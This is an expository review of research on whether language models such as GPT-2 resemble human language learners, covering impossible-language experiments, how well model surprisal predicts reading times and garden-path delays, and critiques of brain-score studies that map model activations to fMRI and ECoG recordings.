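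Under the constituent rule, the distance between verb and marker varies from one word to five, so a learner has to work out where the object ends. If GPT-2 learned this rule faster than the counting rule, it would show a preference like the one linguists attribute to people. Hunter doesn't predict the result, and admits that the test would be hard to build, since linguists disagree about where some constituents end and a program would have to find those boundaries in millions of sentences.

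The same objection applies to Ziv and colleagues, who also compared a marker some distance from the verb with one next to it. The experiments on English questions described in the previous section come closer to what Hunter wants, but their training examples fitted both rules. Those experiments show which rule a transformer adopts when the evidence is ambiguous, whereas Hunter's comparison would show how readily it learns each rule when the evidence is clear.

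### Does one easy impossible language settle the matter?

Bowers and Mitchell think the successes in these experiments are decisive but the failures prove nothing. They base the second claim on the "no free lunch" theorems, which imply that every learner, including a language model, does badly on some data. For example, there are 16 sequences of four 0s and 1s. A learner sees the first three symbols of a sequence and has to predict the fourth. Each opening has two possible endings and the learner can choose only one, so it will be right for exactly eight of the sequences whatever rule it uses. If it expects the symbols to alternate, it is right about 0101 and wrong about 0100.

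They are clearly right about random shuffles. Anyone who knows English can more or less work out the order of the six words in the bookshelf sentence. After a random shuffle, all 720 orders are equally likely, which can raise the sentence's surprisal by as much as log₂ 720, or about 9.5 bits. That is about 1.6 bits per word, enough to triple the perplexity for any learner, human or machine. In *Large language models are not about natural language*, Bolhuis and colleagues add that randomly shuffled text has no structure and so is not a language, not even an impossible one.

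Bowers and Mitchell also discount the fixed shuffles for each sentence length, since a learner has to master a separate random order for every length. This is a reasonable point about the amount of data required, but it does not apply to shuffles within groups of three, which follow a single short rule. As with reversed text, each shuffled sentence corresponds to exactly one original, so an ideal learner would have the same perplexity on both. GPT-2 small had higher perplexity on the shuffled text in Kallini and colleagues' experiment and in all 12 languages that Yang and colleagues tested. The theorems imply that a learner must fail somewhere, but they do not determine where, so GPT-2's failures on these shuffles depend on its own properties.

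Bowers and Mitchell consider models' successes in learning impossible languages decisive because they think people cannot learn such languages, so a model that learns one easily does not learn as people do. This would refute the claim that an LLM learns exactly as a child does. Futrell and Mahowald do not make that claim, because they think a learner can be informative without being limited to human languages.

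Bowers and Mitchell say that in 2024 Kallini and colleagues found only two impossible languages that were harder to learn than English, while Futrell and Mahowald answer that all of them were harder. Futrell and Mahowald are right that each altered language had higher perplexity than its control, and Bowers and Mitchell are right that several of the differences were small. Small differences help show which languages GPT-2 learns more easily, but they matter much less to whether it is as restricted as Chomsky thinks children are. On that question the evidence favours the critics, because a learner that acquires a counting rule almost as well as an ordinary one is not strictly barred from learning counting rules.

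In *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible natural languages*, Kallini and Potts (2025) propose training models on pairs of possible and impossible languages, identifying the biases behind the results, and redesigning the models until they separate the two kinds better. For example, many current models have effectively perfect memory over long stretches of text. Kallini and Potts suspect that a model with less memory would depend more on nearby words and so behave more like people. They want researchers to stop treating the question as a test that models pass or fail, and they consider disagreements between models and people as useful as agreements.

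This is a sensible way to study learning, but it needs a safeguard against the flexibility that Roberts and Pashler criticised. If every result is informative, no result can count against the programme. The memory proposal avoids this problem because it predicts that a particular change will make a model more human-like, and that prediction could be wrong. Kallini and Potts also hope that models could eventually provide evidence about whether a language is possible, but the models would first have to agree with independent evidence about people.

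### What can people not learn?

The most cited human experiment is by Musso, Moro and colleagues (2003), in *Broca's Area and the Language Instinct*. They scanned the brains of native German speakers while teaching them real grammatical rules of Italian or Japanese, along with invented rules that used the same vocabulary but broke the principles of universal grammar, for instance by marking negation at a fixed position counted in words. As participants learned, activity in Broca's area, a region of the left frontal lobe that contributes to grammar, increased for the real rules but not for the invented ones.

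Sources disagree about what the participants learned. *Artificial grammar learning*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Cognitive and Brain Sciences, describes the study as showing that people can learn a new language if it follows natural principles but not if it breaks them. Futrell and Mahowald write that the participants learned the impossible version of Italian about as accurately and as fast as the real one. The study's abstract claims a difference only in brain activity. This evidence supports the weaker conclusion that people process the two kinds of rule differently, not that they cannot learn the impossible kind.

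A defender of Chomsky can accept this. Hunter remarks that people may well learn a counting rule in a simple experiment by using mental abilities other than those for language, much as they might solve a puzzle. Linguists claim that a child cannot acquire such a rule naturally. That claim is very hard to test because, as Kallini and Potts point out, it would be deeply unethical to raise a child with only an impossible language. Laboratory studies with adults are short, and the participants' native languages influence the results. Chemla and Nefdt mention a study from 1993 in which researchers taught Berber and Epun, an invented language with impossible rules, to a man named Christopher. He had an exceptional gift for languages, so his results are a poor guide to what children in general can learn.

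Most of the case therefore rests on existing languages. None is known to have counting rules, and linguists attribute this to limits on what children can learn. Bolhuis and colleagues state that children cannot acquire patterns based on linear order, citing Chomsky's work from 1971. This explanation is plausible, but it is inferred from the absence of such rules. Leivada and colleagues, who doubt that models know much grammar, nevertheless write that there is "no solid evidence of what exactly is unlearnable in humans and why".

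There is better evidence about implausible languages, because researchers can teach small ones to volunteers. Jennifer Culbertson and colleagues found that English-speaking adults and children learn noun phrases more easily when the adjective and the number are on the same side of the noun. Speakers of languages that put them on opposite sides showed the same bias. The preference was mild, and people could still learn the other orders. Xu and colleagues found a similarly mild preference in their models, though for other word orders, and argue that general learning biases may therefore be enough to produce it.

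The evidence that people and networks differ is stronger for how they process a language than for whether they can learn it. In Musso and colleagues' participants, a brain region responded differently to real and invented rules. In Mitchell and Bowers's recurrent networks, largely the same weights handled natural and unnatural structures, and Kallini and colleagues' GPT-2 models handled adjacent and counted markers by the same steps. Brain scans and network weights are very different measurements, so the contrast is only suggestive. It is also not specific to transformers' success, since a network could respond to counting rules differently from people and still process ordinary English much as they do.

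## Do language models predict what people find hard to read?

Reading experiments test whether a model trained on ordinary text gives low probabilities to the words that slow people down. In ordinary prose it mostly does, and for years the models that predicted the next word better also predicted reading times better. Since about 2022, however, researchers have found that models match reading times less well once they predict the next word too accurately. Models also greatly underestimate how long people take to read sentences that mislead them.

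### How researchers score the fit

In a self-paced reading experiment, a person presses a key to reveal each word of a text, and a computer records the time between presses. In an eye-tracking experiment, a camera records how long the person's eyes stay on each word. Much of the research reuses two collections of data from these experiments. The Natural Stories Corpus contains self-paced reading times from 181 people for ten stories, about 10,000 words in all. The Dundee Corpus contains eye-tracking data from ten people who read 67 newspaper editorials, about 51,500 words.

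Long words take longer to read whether or not they are predictable, so researchers compare two regressions, which are equations that estimate reading time from properties of each word. The baseline regression of Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, used the word's length and its position in the sentence, plus two details of the eye movements where these were available. The full regression adds the word's surprisal under a language model:

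reading time = baseline terms + a × surprisal

The model's score is the gain in log-likelihood, which measures how much more probable the observed reading times are under the full regression than under the baseline. Suppose a reader spends 340 milliseconds on a word for which the baseline estimates 300 and the full regression 320. If the errors of both regressions follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 50 milliseconds, the log-likelihood of this observation rises by (40² − 20²) / (2 × 50²), or 0.24. Researchers add up these gains and losses over hundreds of thousands of observations.

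The regression estimates *a*, the number of milliseconds per bit, from the reading data. If a model's surprisals were all halved, *a* would double and the score would stay the same. The score therefore depends on how a model ranks and spaces words by difficulty, so a model can score well even if its surprisals are too low overall.

Researchers could estimate a word's probability by asking people to guess the next word and counting the guesses, but this fails for unlikely words. Yoshida, Isono and colleagues (2026), in *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects*, point out that surprisal theory predicts the same reduction in reading difficulty when a word's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.0099 as when it rises from 0.01 to 0.99, because both reduce surprisal by 6.6 bits. A few hundred guesses would reveal the second difference but not the first.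 A language model avoids this problem because it gives a probability for every word.

### From better fit to worse fit

In most studies until about 2022, models with lower perplexity fitted reading times better. This held for recurrent networks, small transformers and models that count short word sequences. It was consistent with surprisal theory, since a better estimate of a word's predictability should better predict how long people spend on it.

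Oh and Schuler found the opposite among larger models. They tested 17 transformers from the GPT-2, GPT-Neo and OPT families, with 124 million to 66 billion weights. In every family and on both collections of reading data, each larger model fitted worse than the one before.

Their next paper, *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best* (2023), reconciled the two findings. Oh and Schuler tested how well eight Pythia transformers, with 70 million to 12 billion weights, predicted reading times at different points in training. Pythia's developers had trained all the models on the same 300 billion tokens in the same order and saved copies along the way. For most of the models, the fit to reading times peaked after about two billion tokens, less than 1% of the training, and then declined. Size made no systematic difference at the peak, but by the end of training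 every larger model fitted worse than every smaller one.

Oh and Schuler also trained eight networks that were no larger than the smallest Pythia model. The one that fitted best had only two layers and vectors of 192 numbers. Smaller networks fitted worse because they had learned too little, and larger ones fitted worse because they predicted too well. The early studies had apparently tested models small enough that the fit still improved with size, while the later ones had tested models past that point.

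One possible explanation for the decline was that large models had memorised test texts that had leaked into their training data. *The Inverse Scaling Effect of Pre-Trained Language Model Surprisal* (Oh, Zhu and Schuler, 2025) found little overlap between five sets of test texts and two large training collections. The decline also appeared in models whose training data barely overlapped with the test texts.

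The exact position of the peak is less certain. The 2023 baseline left out word frequency, and surprisal partly reflects how common a word is, so Oh and Schuler acknowledge that including frequency might move the peak. The decline does not depend on this omission, because an earlier study of four GPT-2 models found it with frequency in the baseline.

Nobody trained these networks on reading times, yet as they learned to predict text, they at first became better at predicting where readers slow down. That is good evidence that a word's predictability affects how people read it. But with further training their predictions of reading times got worse, so a model can improve at language while becoming less like a reader. The same network, trained on the same text, resembles readers more or less closely depending on when its training stops. We would expect this if a general learner passes through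 a human-like stage without having a human-like mechanism.

Cotterell sees a problem for surprisal theory too. For two decades, most researchers assumed that readers' expectations match the statistics of written text, so a better model of text would be a better model of readers. The decline contradicts this assumption, at least for the kinds of text developers have trained models on. Cotterell leaves open whether models trained on conversation would behave differently.

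### Knowledge that readers don't have

In *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (2026), Byung-Doh Oh and Tal Linzen argue that accurate predictions are a disadvantage in modeling human reading because people are much worse at predicting text than today's LLMs. They attribute the difference to LLMs' memory, both of what they learned in training and of the text they are currently processing.

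Their main example of the first kind is the sentence "Elvis Presley was born in the city of Tupelo". A reader who knows where Elvis was born will find *Tupelo* easy, but many readers never learned it or have forgotten. The fact probably appears many times in an LLM's training data, which can contain up to 15 trillion words and includes Wikipedia. LLMs also forget little, and researchers have extracted long passages of training text from them word for word. The same applies to idioms such as "spill the beans", of which people know fewer than LLMs do, and to famous documents such as the Declaration of Independence.

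Oh and Schuler's analysis of the 17 transformers supports this explanation. The words on which larger models did worse were mainly names, other nouns and adjectives. After *Elvis*, a large model gives *Presley* a probability close to one, but people take longer to read a famous name than a common noun such as *singer*. On these words, the average surprisal of the largest and smallest models typically differed by more than 2 bits.

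The same mechanism also causes overestimates. Large models assign lower surprisals overall, so the regression compensates with more milliseconds per bit. But small and large models assign similar surprisals to words such as *could* and *would*, so for large models the regression overestimates the time readers spend on them.

Oh and Linzen also cite a study in which extra training on biology and physics textbooks made models better at predicting the reading times of experts in those subjects, but too much of it made the predictions worse. This fits the idea that a model predicts a reader best when its knowledge roughly matches the reader's. Oh and Linzen concede that the evidence is mostly correlational and propose a direct test, in which readers fill in a questionnaire on the facts in a text so that researchers can compare the reading times of those who knew a fact and those who did not.

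Models and readers may differ in more than how much they know. A reader who has no idea where Elvis was born will still expect a city, and will probably find any plausible city fairly easy to read. Training rewards a model only for predicting the exact next word, so it learns to concentrate probability on *Tupelo*. Oh and Linzen suggest training objectives that also give credit for words with similar meanings. Making a trained model's probabilities more even has already improved the fit to reading times.

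### Memory that readers don't have

A transformer can also draw on every earlier word in its context window, which may hold thousands or millions of words, but people quickly forget the exact wording of what they have read. Vaidya, Turek and Huth (2023), in *Humans and language models diverge when predicting repeating text*, designed an experiment to show this difference.

They took five passages of 40 to 100 words from spoken stories and showed each one two to four times in a row to 100 online participants. Words appeared one at a time for 400 milliseconds each. About every 13 words, the presentation paused and participants typed their guess for the next word, with the last ten words on the screen. GPT-2 processed the same texts, and they compared its accuracy on each word with the share of people who guessed that word.

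When participants saw a passage three times, the correlation between GPT-2's accuracy and theirs at predicting each word fell from 0.87 on the first presentation to 0.24 on the second and 0.05 on the third. People improved slightly each time, while GPT-2 was almost perfect after a single presentation. GPT-2's improvement came from particular attention operations from the sixth of its twelve layers onward. When the current word had occurred before, these operations gave most weight to the word that had followed it last time, in effect copying the earlier text.

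Vaidya and colleagues then changed the sixth layer so that attention weakened with distance, following the curve psychologists use to describe human forgetting. They set the strength of this effect using people's guesses for one passage and tested the changed model on the other four. On repeated text, its accuracy came much closer to people's, but it matched people slightly less well on the first presentation.

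The second presentation showed that GPT-2 and people use their memory of the text very differently. A researcher who had seen only the first presentation could have taken the correlation of 0.87 as strong evidence that they use similar mechanisms. The experiment measured guesses, but reading times from another study also suggest a difference in memory, since people sped up less on repeated passages than they would have if they had remembered them word for word.

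### Sentences that mislead the reader

Ordinary prose contains few sentences that separate predictability from other sources of difficulty, so psycholinguists construct them. A garden-path sentence leads readers towards one interpretation and then contradicts it. In "The girl fed the lamb was upset because she asked for beef", most readers first assume that the girl gave food to a lamb. At *was*, they discover that somebody fed lamb to the girl. Adding *who was* after *girl* prevents the mistake, so the extra time readers spend on the shorter version measures how much being misled slows them down.

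In 2021, Marten van Schijndel and Tal Linzen introduced a method for converting a model's surprisal into a predicted delay. Researchers first estimate how many milliseconds each bit of surprisal adds to reading time on ordinary sentences, then apply that rate to the garden-path sentences. If surprisal is the only source of difficulty, the same rate should work for both. Unlike the log-likelihood score, this test shows whether the size of the predicted effect is right.

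Kuan-Jung Huang and colleagues applied the method in 2024 to the self-paced reading times of 2,000 people. *Why are language models less surprised than humans?* (Timkey, Dillon and Linzen, 2026) reports that these readers took more than 300 milliseconds longer over the three words starting at *was* than over the same words in the clear version. GPT-2's surprisal for those words was about 4 bits higher. At roughly 2 milliseconds per bit, the predicted delay is about 8 milliseconds, nearly 40 times too small.

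The table shows three kinds of garden path from Huang and colleagues' data. The last two columns, from Yoshida and colleagues, give the share of the human delay that GPT-2 small predicted at the word after *remained*, before and after the special training described below.

| Sentence | First interpretation | Correct interpretation | Share predicted by ordinary GPT-2 | After special training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
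| The girl fed the lamb remained calm | The girl gave food to the lamb | Somebody fed the girl lamb, and she remained calm | 7% | 73% |
| The girl found the lamb remained calm | The girl came across the lamb | The girl discovered that the lamb remained calm | 19% | 83% |
| When the girl attacked the lamb remained calm | The girl attacked the lamb | The girl attacked, and the lamb remained calm | 15% | 73% |

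Ordinary GPT-2 correctly predicts the direction of every effect but underestimates the size. We would expect any good learner of text to get the direction right, since writers less often use the structures that these misleading sentences turn out to have. *Syntactic Surprisal From Neural Models Predicts, But Underestimates, Human Processing Difficulty* (2022) reports that a measure of how unexpected a word's grammatical role is, rather than the word itself, also rises at the point where the sentence becomes clear, but that it too underestimates the human delay.

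Oh and Linzen suggest that LLMs might have less trouble than people because they can keep several interpretations of a sentence available at once. Timkey and colleagues tested this idea with networks that predict a sentence's grammatical structure along with its next word. They limited how many candidate structures each network could keep, trying twelve limits from one to 1,000. Limits of two to ten gave the largest garden-path effects, but these were still far smaller than people's. The gap remained even when the researchers deleted every structure that fitted the correct interpretation. The networks then had only an interpretation under which the next word was ungrammatical, but they still gave that word too high a probability to match people's difficulty.

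The same networks fitted ordinary sentences better when they kept more structures, so no single limit would suit both kinds of reading. Timkey and colleagues conclude that readers probably do extra work, such as reanalysing the sentence, that a word's probability doesn't capture. A 2025 eye-tracking study they cite supports this. Surprisal accounted for garden-path delays when the confusing word did not send readers back to earlier words, but it greatly underestimated how often readers went back.

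### Can training make a model stumble like a person?

Yoshida and colleagues instead trained GPT-2 further on garden-path sentences and people's reading times for them, adjusting the weights until its surprisals matched the delays. They tested it on sentences whose ambiguous verbs did not appear in the training set. The share of the human delay that GPT-2 small captured on these new sentences rose to between 73% and 83%. Training on one kind of garden path also improved predictions for the others. For example, training on sentences like the one with *fed* raised the predicted delay for the *found* type from 9.6 to 51.5 milliseconds. The model also fitted ordinary reading times better than before, though its perplexity on one set of stories rose from 53 to 80.

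A transformer that predicted tiny delays can therefore learn to predict large ones. Yoshida and colleagues use this result to answer researchers who had concluded that surprisal cannot explain garden paths. But they also ask what evidence could refute surprisal theory if researchers may retrain a model whenever it fails.

Cotterell proves the general point behind this worry, which is that under mild conditions, any pattern of difficulty is linearly related to the surprisals of some language model. Suppose three words could come next, with difficulties of 1, 2 and 3. Raising 2 to the power of minus each difficulty gives weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, and dividing these by their sum, 7/8, gives probabilities of 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. The surprisals are then 0.81, 1.81 and 2.81 bits, so difficulty equals surprisal plus 0.19 for every word. The same method would work if the difficulties were 3, 1 and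 2.

Surprisal theory therefore makes no testable prediction until researchers choose its probabilities without relying on reading times. Cotterell compares retraining on reading times to the search for Vulcan, a planet that astronomers proposed to explain irregularities in Mercury's orbit and never found. Roberts and Pashler's objection applies here too, because a fit to garden-path sentences is little evidence for the theory if researchers could have fit any result.

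Retraining has had limited success in practice. Readers spend longer on *attacked* in "The reporter that the senator attacked" than in "The reporter that attacked the senator". Ordinary surprisal tends to predict the opposite, because the reader already has more context for the verb in the first sentence. When Yoshida and colleagues retrained GPT-2 on such pairs, even the best version captured only 22% of the human difference, and the fit to ordinary reading times usually got worse. Cotterell's proof implies that a language model with the right surprisals exists, but this training did not find it, so what a transformer could represent was again a poor guide to what it learned.

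### Nested clauses and the wrong noun

Readers also struggle with nested clauses. In "The rat the cat the dog chased loved ate the malt", the dog chased the cat, the cat loved the rat, and the rat ate the malt. Many readers can't work out who did the eating when they reach *ate*. Michael Hahn and colleagues reported in 2022 that GPT-2's surprisals don't predict how much readers slow down at the main verb of such sentences. One explanation is that several nouns compete in a reader's memory, while a transformer can retrieve many earlier words at once.

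People make a milder error when a sentence contains competing nouns. In "The key to the cabinets were rusty", the verb should be *was*, but people read *were* faster than they do in "The key to the cabinet were rusty", as though *cabinets* had made the plural acceptable. Psycholinguists call this agreement attraction. In people, it appears reliably only when the subject is singular and the sentence is ungrammatical.

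In *Diverging Transformer Predictions for Human Sentence Processing*, von der Malsburg and Padó (2026) tested whether eleven transformers, with between about 120 million and 4 billion weights, show the whole pattern, including no effect where people show none. They compared the models' predictions with published reading times for two constructions, one with a prepositional phrase and one with a relative clause. The table gives four of the eight comparisons.

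| Sentence | Effect of the noun that isn't the subject on people | Effect on the eleven models |
|---|---|---|
| The slogan on the posters were designed | Verb is faster than after *poster* | All eleven give the verb lower surprisal, by 2.4 bits on average |
| The slogans on the poster was designed | No reliable effect | Nine give the verb lower surprisal than after *posters* |
| The marines who the officer want to promote | Verb is faster than after *marine* | Most give the verb lower surprisal, but none of the three XGLM models does |
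| The marine who the officers want to promote | No reliable effect | Ten give the verb lower surprisal than after *marines* |

The models came close to people on prepositional phrases, apart from the extra effect in the second row, but no model reproduced the full human pattern on relative clauses. The models' results also differed from each other, and the effect in the last row contradicts every account of attraction, since these accounts predict either a slower verb or no effect. Earlier studies that tested only prepositional phrases, often with a single model, had reached much more favourable conclusions.

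Nair and Phillips add that LLM probabilities do not fully capture how people respond when a sentence swaps who did what to whom, as when a customer serves a waitress. The probabilities also do not separate a word's association with the topic from how strongly the sentence leads a reader to expect it, as psycholinguists try to do.

### Did the models copy the errors?

Von der Malsburg and Padó suggest that when models show agreement attraction, they may have learned it from errors in their training text. Speakers produce phrases like "the key to the cabinets were" more often than "the key to the cabinet were". They note that this could explain why models from the same family, which tend to share training data, gave similar results.

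Copying might also explain the difference between the two constructions, if people write more attraction errors after prepositional phrases than inside relative clauses. Nobody in this debate has yet counted such errors in the training data. A more decisive experiment would be to remove sentences with attraction errors from a training corpus, train new models on the rest, and test them on the sentences in the table. If the new models still showed the effect, it would have to come from how the networks store or retrieve words.

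### Does a human-like memory restore the fit?

If superhuman memory causes the mismatch, weakening it should improve the fit. Stopping training early, at two billion tokens, does improve it, though that is still about twenty times the number of words a child hears by age 12. Several studies have also improved the fit by limiting access to earlier words. Tatsuki Kuribayashi and colleagues gave models only a few recent words of context and predicted English and Japanese reading times better. Hahn and colleagues replaced the full context with an incomplete one, in which common words were most likely to be missing, and reduced the error on nested clauses. Timkey and Linzen built a recurrent network with a single attention operation, which limits how much it can retrieve at once, and it showed some of the confusion between similar nouns that people show.

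Not all of these results count equally. Andrea de Varda and Marco Marelli made already trained GPT-2 models favour recent words, which improved the fit to reading times. But they used those reading times to choose the strength of the preference, and the best value was very small. Cotterell gives more credit to Hahn and colleagues, whose rule for what to forget comes from an analysis of how to use a limited memory well. But the probabilities in their model still come from GPT-2, which nobody chose for its resemblance to a human reader.

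The strongest counter-evidence comes from Thamma and Heilbron (2025), in *Human-like Fleeting Memory Improves Language Learning but Impairs Reading Time Prediction*. They trained pairs of small transformers, one with fading memory and one without, on the kind and amount of text that children encounter. The fading memory kept the last few words perfectly and gave less and less weight to older ones. The two models in each pair had the same starting weights and order of training data, so they differed only in memory.

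Fading memory made the models better at predicting text and at tests of grammar, but worse at predicting reading times. The usual explanation for such a split is that a model has memorised rare words and so gives them too little surprisal, but that did not account for this result. Luo and colleagues' explanation implies that human-like limits should bring a model closer to people, and the result counts against this. The form of the limit may have been wrong, since people probably forget by phrase and by relevance as well as by distance. But anyone defending the memory explanation now has to say in advance which kind of forgetting should help.

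### Do recurrent networks do as well?

A recurrent network has to compress everything it has read into a summary of fixed size, which it updates with each word. Many psychologists think people do something similar, which is why Oh and Linzen recommend returning to such networks. Transformers had matched human data better than the older recurrent networks in some comparisons, but they were also better at language, so it was unclear whether their architecture or their language ability explained the closer match.

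Michaelov, Arnett and Bergen (2024), in *Revenge of the Fallen?*, compared Pythia transformers with two newer recurrent designs, RWKV and Mamba, which perform about as well as transformers of the same size. All the models were trained on the same 300 billion tokens and ranged from about 130 million to 3 billion weights. The human data came from 12 experiments, six on reading or response times and six on the N400, an electrical brain response that is larger for less expected words. The recurrent models predicted these data as well as the transformers did, and sometimes better. In all six N400 experiments, the best-fitting model was recurrent.

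Nair and Phillips mention a third kind of model, based on predictive coding, a theory in which each level of the brain predicts the activity of the level below. It predicts ordinary reading times about as well as language models of similar size. Thus a network that keeps every earlier word, one that compresses them and one built on a theory of the brain can all fit human data about equally well. We would expect this from the flexibility argument, and it means we can't tell from the fit to ordinary reading which of these mechanisms people use.

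Garden-path sentences could in principle distinguish the designs, because they slow readers a lot and text gives little direct information about how much. So far they have not done so. Huang and colleagues tested a recurrent network alongside GPT-2, and the surprisals from both models predicted much smaller delays than readers experienced.

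## Does predicting brain activity show that a model works like the brain?

Reading times give researchers one number per word, and models of very different designs predict those numbers about equally well. A brain recording gives thousands of numbers per sentence, so it could in principle reveal more about the steps people use to process language. The internal activations of language models predict such recordings, and some neuroscientists have concluded that brains and models share computational principles. Later analyses traced much of the best-known evidence to flaws in how researchers tested the models and to simple properties such as sentence length. Language models still predict some brain activity after these problems are accounted for, but a network can do so without working as a brain does.

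### How researchers compute a brain score

A brain score measures how accurately a model's activations predict brain activity. The most influential version comes from Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues (2021), in *The neural architecture of language*. For their main set of recordings, the steps were:

1. Ten volunteers read short passages in an fMRI scanner, one sentence at a time. The scanner tracks blood oxygen, which changes with neural activity, in small cubes of tissue called voxels. The researchers kept only voxels in the language network, a set of frontal and temporal regions, mainly in the left hemisphere, that respond more to sentences than to strings of nonwords.
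2. They ran the same sentences through a language model and recorded the activations in one of its layers. For GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, this gave 1,600 numbers per sentence.
3. For each voxel, they used 80% of the sentences to fit a linear map. The map multiplies each of the 1,600 numbers by its own weight and adds up the results to estimate the voxel's response.
4. They used the map to predict responses to the other 20% of the sentences, and correlated the predictions with the recorded responses. They did this five times, with a different 20% each time.
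5. They took the median over voxels and participants and divided it by the noise ceiling, an estimate of the highest correlation that any model could reach with such noisy recordings.

They repeated the procedure for every layer and reported the best layer's result. The noise ceiling for these recordings was 0.32, so a model whose predictions correlated with the responses at 0.32 would score 100%. That correlation accounts for only about 10% of the variance in the recordings (0.32² ≈ 0.10).

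Schrimpf and colleagues also used two smaller datasets. In one, five people read single sentences word by word while electrodes on the surface of the brain recorded their brain activity, a method called electrocorticography (ECoG). In the other, five people listened to stories in an fMRI scanner. The noise ceilings were 0.17 for the ECoG data and 0.20 for the fMRI data.

### A second source of flexibility

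The larger of the two passage experiments had 384 sentences, and the researchers estimated 1,600 weights for each voxel from about 307 of them. When a map has more weights than data points, some choice of weights will nearly always fit the data exactly, just as a cubic curve can pass through any four points. Each voxel has its own map, so the maps for the whole language network have millions of weights, which add to the flexibility of the transformer itself.

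Testing on held-out sentences helps guard against overfitting, because a map that has only memorised noise will fail on new sentences. Most researchers also penalise large weights, a method called ridge regression, though Schrimpf and colleagues did not. But a map that passes the test can still make different models look alike. For example, a voxel might respond more strongly the more unexpected a sentence is. One network might represent unexpectedness in a single unit, and another might spread it across 500 units. A linear map could recover it from either network, and both would get the same score.

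*Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* examines a similar problem in vision research, using 20 image models and 4.5 million human judgements about which object in a set is the odd one out. The researchers generated artificial judgements from one model at a time, then fitted all 20 models to those judgements through linear maps. The best-fitting model was sometimes not the one that had produced the judgements.

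Larger models usually have more activations per layer, so the map has more weights to adjust. *Larger language models better align with neural representations of natural language* reports that bigger models fit brain data better, but AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) found in *From Language to Cognition* that size did not reliably predict fit once they controlled for the number of activations. The number of weights cannot fully explain the fit, though, because *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* still finds correlations with fMRI responses after reducing the activations to fewer dimensions.

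### The founding claims

Schrimpf and colleagues scored 43 models, ranging from fixed word vectors to recurrent networks and transformers. GPT-2 XL did best overall, scoring close to 100% on the passages and single sentences and 32% on the stories. Models that predicted the next word better tended to have higher brain scores (r = 0.44). Performance on other language tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical or whether one sentence follows from another, did not predict brain scores. The researchers took this as evidence that "predictive processing fundamentally shapes the language comprehension mechanisms" of the brain. Even networks with random weights scored well above chance, which the researchers attributed to the transformer architecture.

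Goldstein, Zada and colleagues (2022), in *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models*, looked for signs that the brain predicts words before they begin. Nine people with epilepsy listened to a 30-minute podcast while ECoG electrodes recorded their brain activity. For each electrode, the researchers fitted maps from a vector for each word to the activity at different times before and after the word started. The maps predicted activity better than chance as early as 800 milliseconds before the word. In a separate experiment, 50 people read a transcript of the podcast and guessed each next word. They were right 28% of the time on average, and the words they guessed correctly more often tended to be those to which GPT-2 gave higher probabilities (r = 0.79).

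Goldstein and colleagues concluded that the brain and models such as GPT-2 share three principles: both predict the next word, compare the prediction with the actual word to compute surprise, and represent words in a way that depends on context. They accept that the internal mechanisms differ, so their claim is mostly about what brains and models compute, and much less about how they compute it.

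### Choosing sentences that raise or lower brain activity

The strongest evidence that language models can predict brain activity comes from *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models* (Tuckute, Sathe and colleagues, 2024). Five people read 1,000 unrelated six-word sentences in a scanner, and the researchers fitted a map from GPT-2 XL's activations to the average response of the left-hemisphere language network. They then used the map to predict the response to about 1.8 million other sentences. They picked the 250 with the highest predictions, which included odd sentences such as "Turin loves me not, nor will", and the 250 with the lowest, which included plain ones such as "We were sitting on the couch."

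Three new participants read the chosen sentences, mixed in with the original 1,000. Their brains responded 85.7% more strongly to the sentences predicted to produce a strong response than to the original ones, and 97.5% less strongly to those predicted to produce a weak response. In four more people, who read sentences of the same kind grouped together, the differences were 12.9% and 56.6%. Across all 1,500 sentences, the predictions correlated with the first group's responses at 0.43. Tuckute and colleagues estimated that noise and differences between people would limit even a perfect model to 0.62.

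This is a real test by Roberts and Pashler's standard, since the sentences and participants were new and the predictions could easily have failed. It is weaker evidence about mechanism. The map predicted one number per sentence, and that number tended to be higher for sentences that were improbable, ungrammatical or implausible, with correlations of about 0.3 for each property. Any system that could detect odd sentences might have chosen many of the same ones. The predictions for the original sentences also stayed accurate when the researchers replaced GPT-2 XL with BERT, a transformer that uses the words on both sides of each word, unlike a person who reads or listens in order.

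### What explains the fit?

A test on held-out sentences is only fair if they are independent of the sentences used to fit the map. Brain responses change slowly, partly for reasons unrelated to language, so the responses to neighbouring sentences resemble each other. Schrimpf and colleagues assigned sentences to the training and test sets at random, so sentences from one passage could end up in both. If a voxel was unusually active during a passage, a map fitted to three of the passage's sentences could correctly predict the response to the fourth without using any information about the words.

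Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, demonstrated the problem with a model that encoded no linguistic information, only which passage each sentence came from and which sentences were close together. When sentences were shuffled before being split into training and test sets, this model predicted responses better than GPT-2 XL in both passage experiments and accounted for about 82% and 63% of the variance that GPT-2 XL explained. The researchers then held out whole passages for testing, which forces such a model's score to zero. GPT-2 XL still predicted some activity, but the ranking of its layers nearly reversed, so earlier studies that picked the best layer using shuffled sentences had probably picked the wrong one.

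Feghhi and colleagues then looked for the simplest properties that could explain the remaining fit. Sentence length, position in the passage and static word vectors, which represent a word by the same numbers in every context, explained most of it for GPT-2 XL. Information about word senses and sentence structure added a little more. Length and position alone explained everything that an untrained GPT-2 XL could predict.

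The 2024 paper covered all three datasets but focused on the passages. The same group, which included Idan Blank, a co-author of the 2021 paper, later examined the three datasets more fully and compared more than 40 models in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, 2026). The table shows that paper's results for GPT-2 XL. The simple features are position and word rate (the number of words in each stretch of recording). For the passages, they also include static word vectors.

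| Recordings | Share of GPT-2 XL's fit that the model without linguistic information explained, shuffled data | Share that simple features explained, whole passages, sentences or stories held out | Where GPT-2 XL significantly improved on the simple features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, fMRI | Over 80% | Over 85% | 3.4% of voxels |
| Single sentences, ECoG | Over 50% | Over 80% | 4.7% of electrodes |
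| Stories, fMRI | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | No region |

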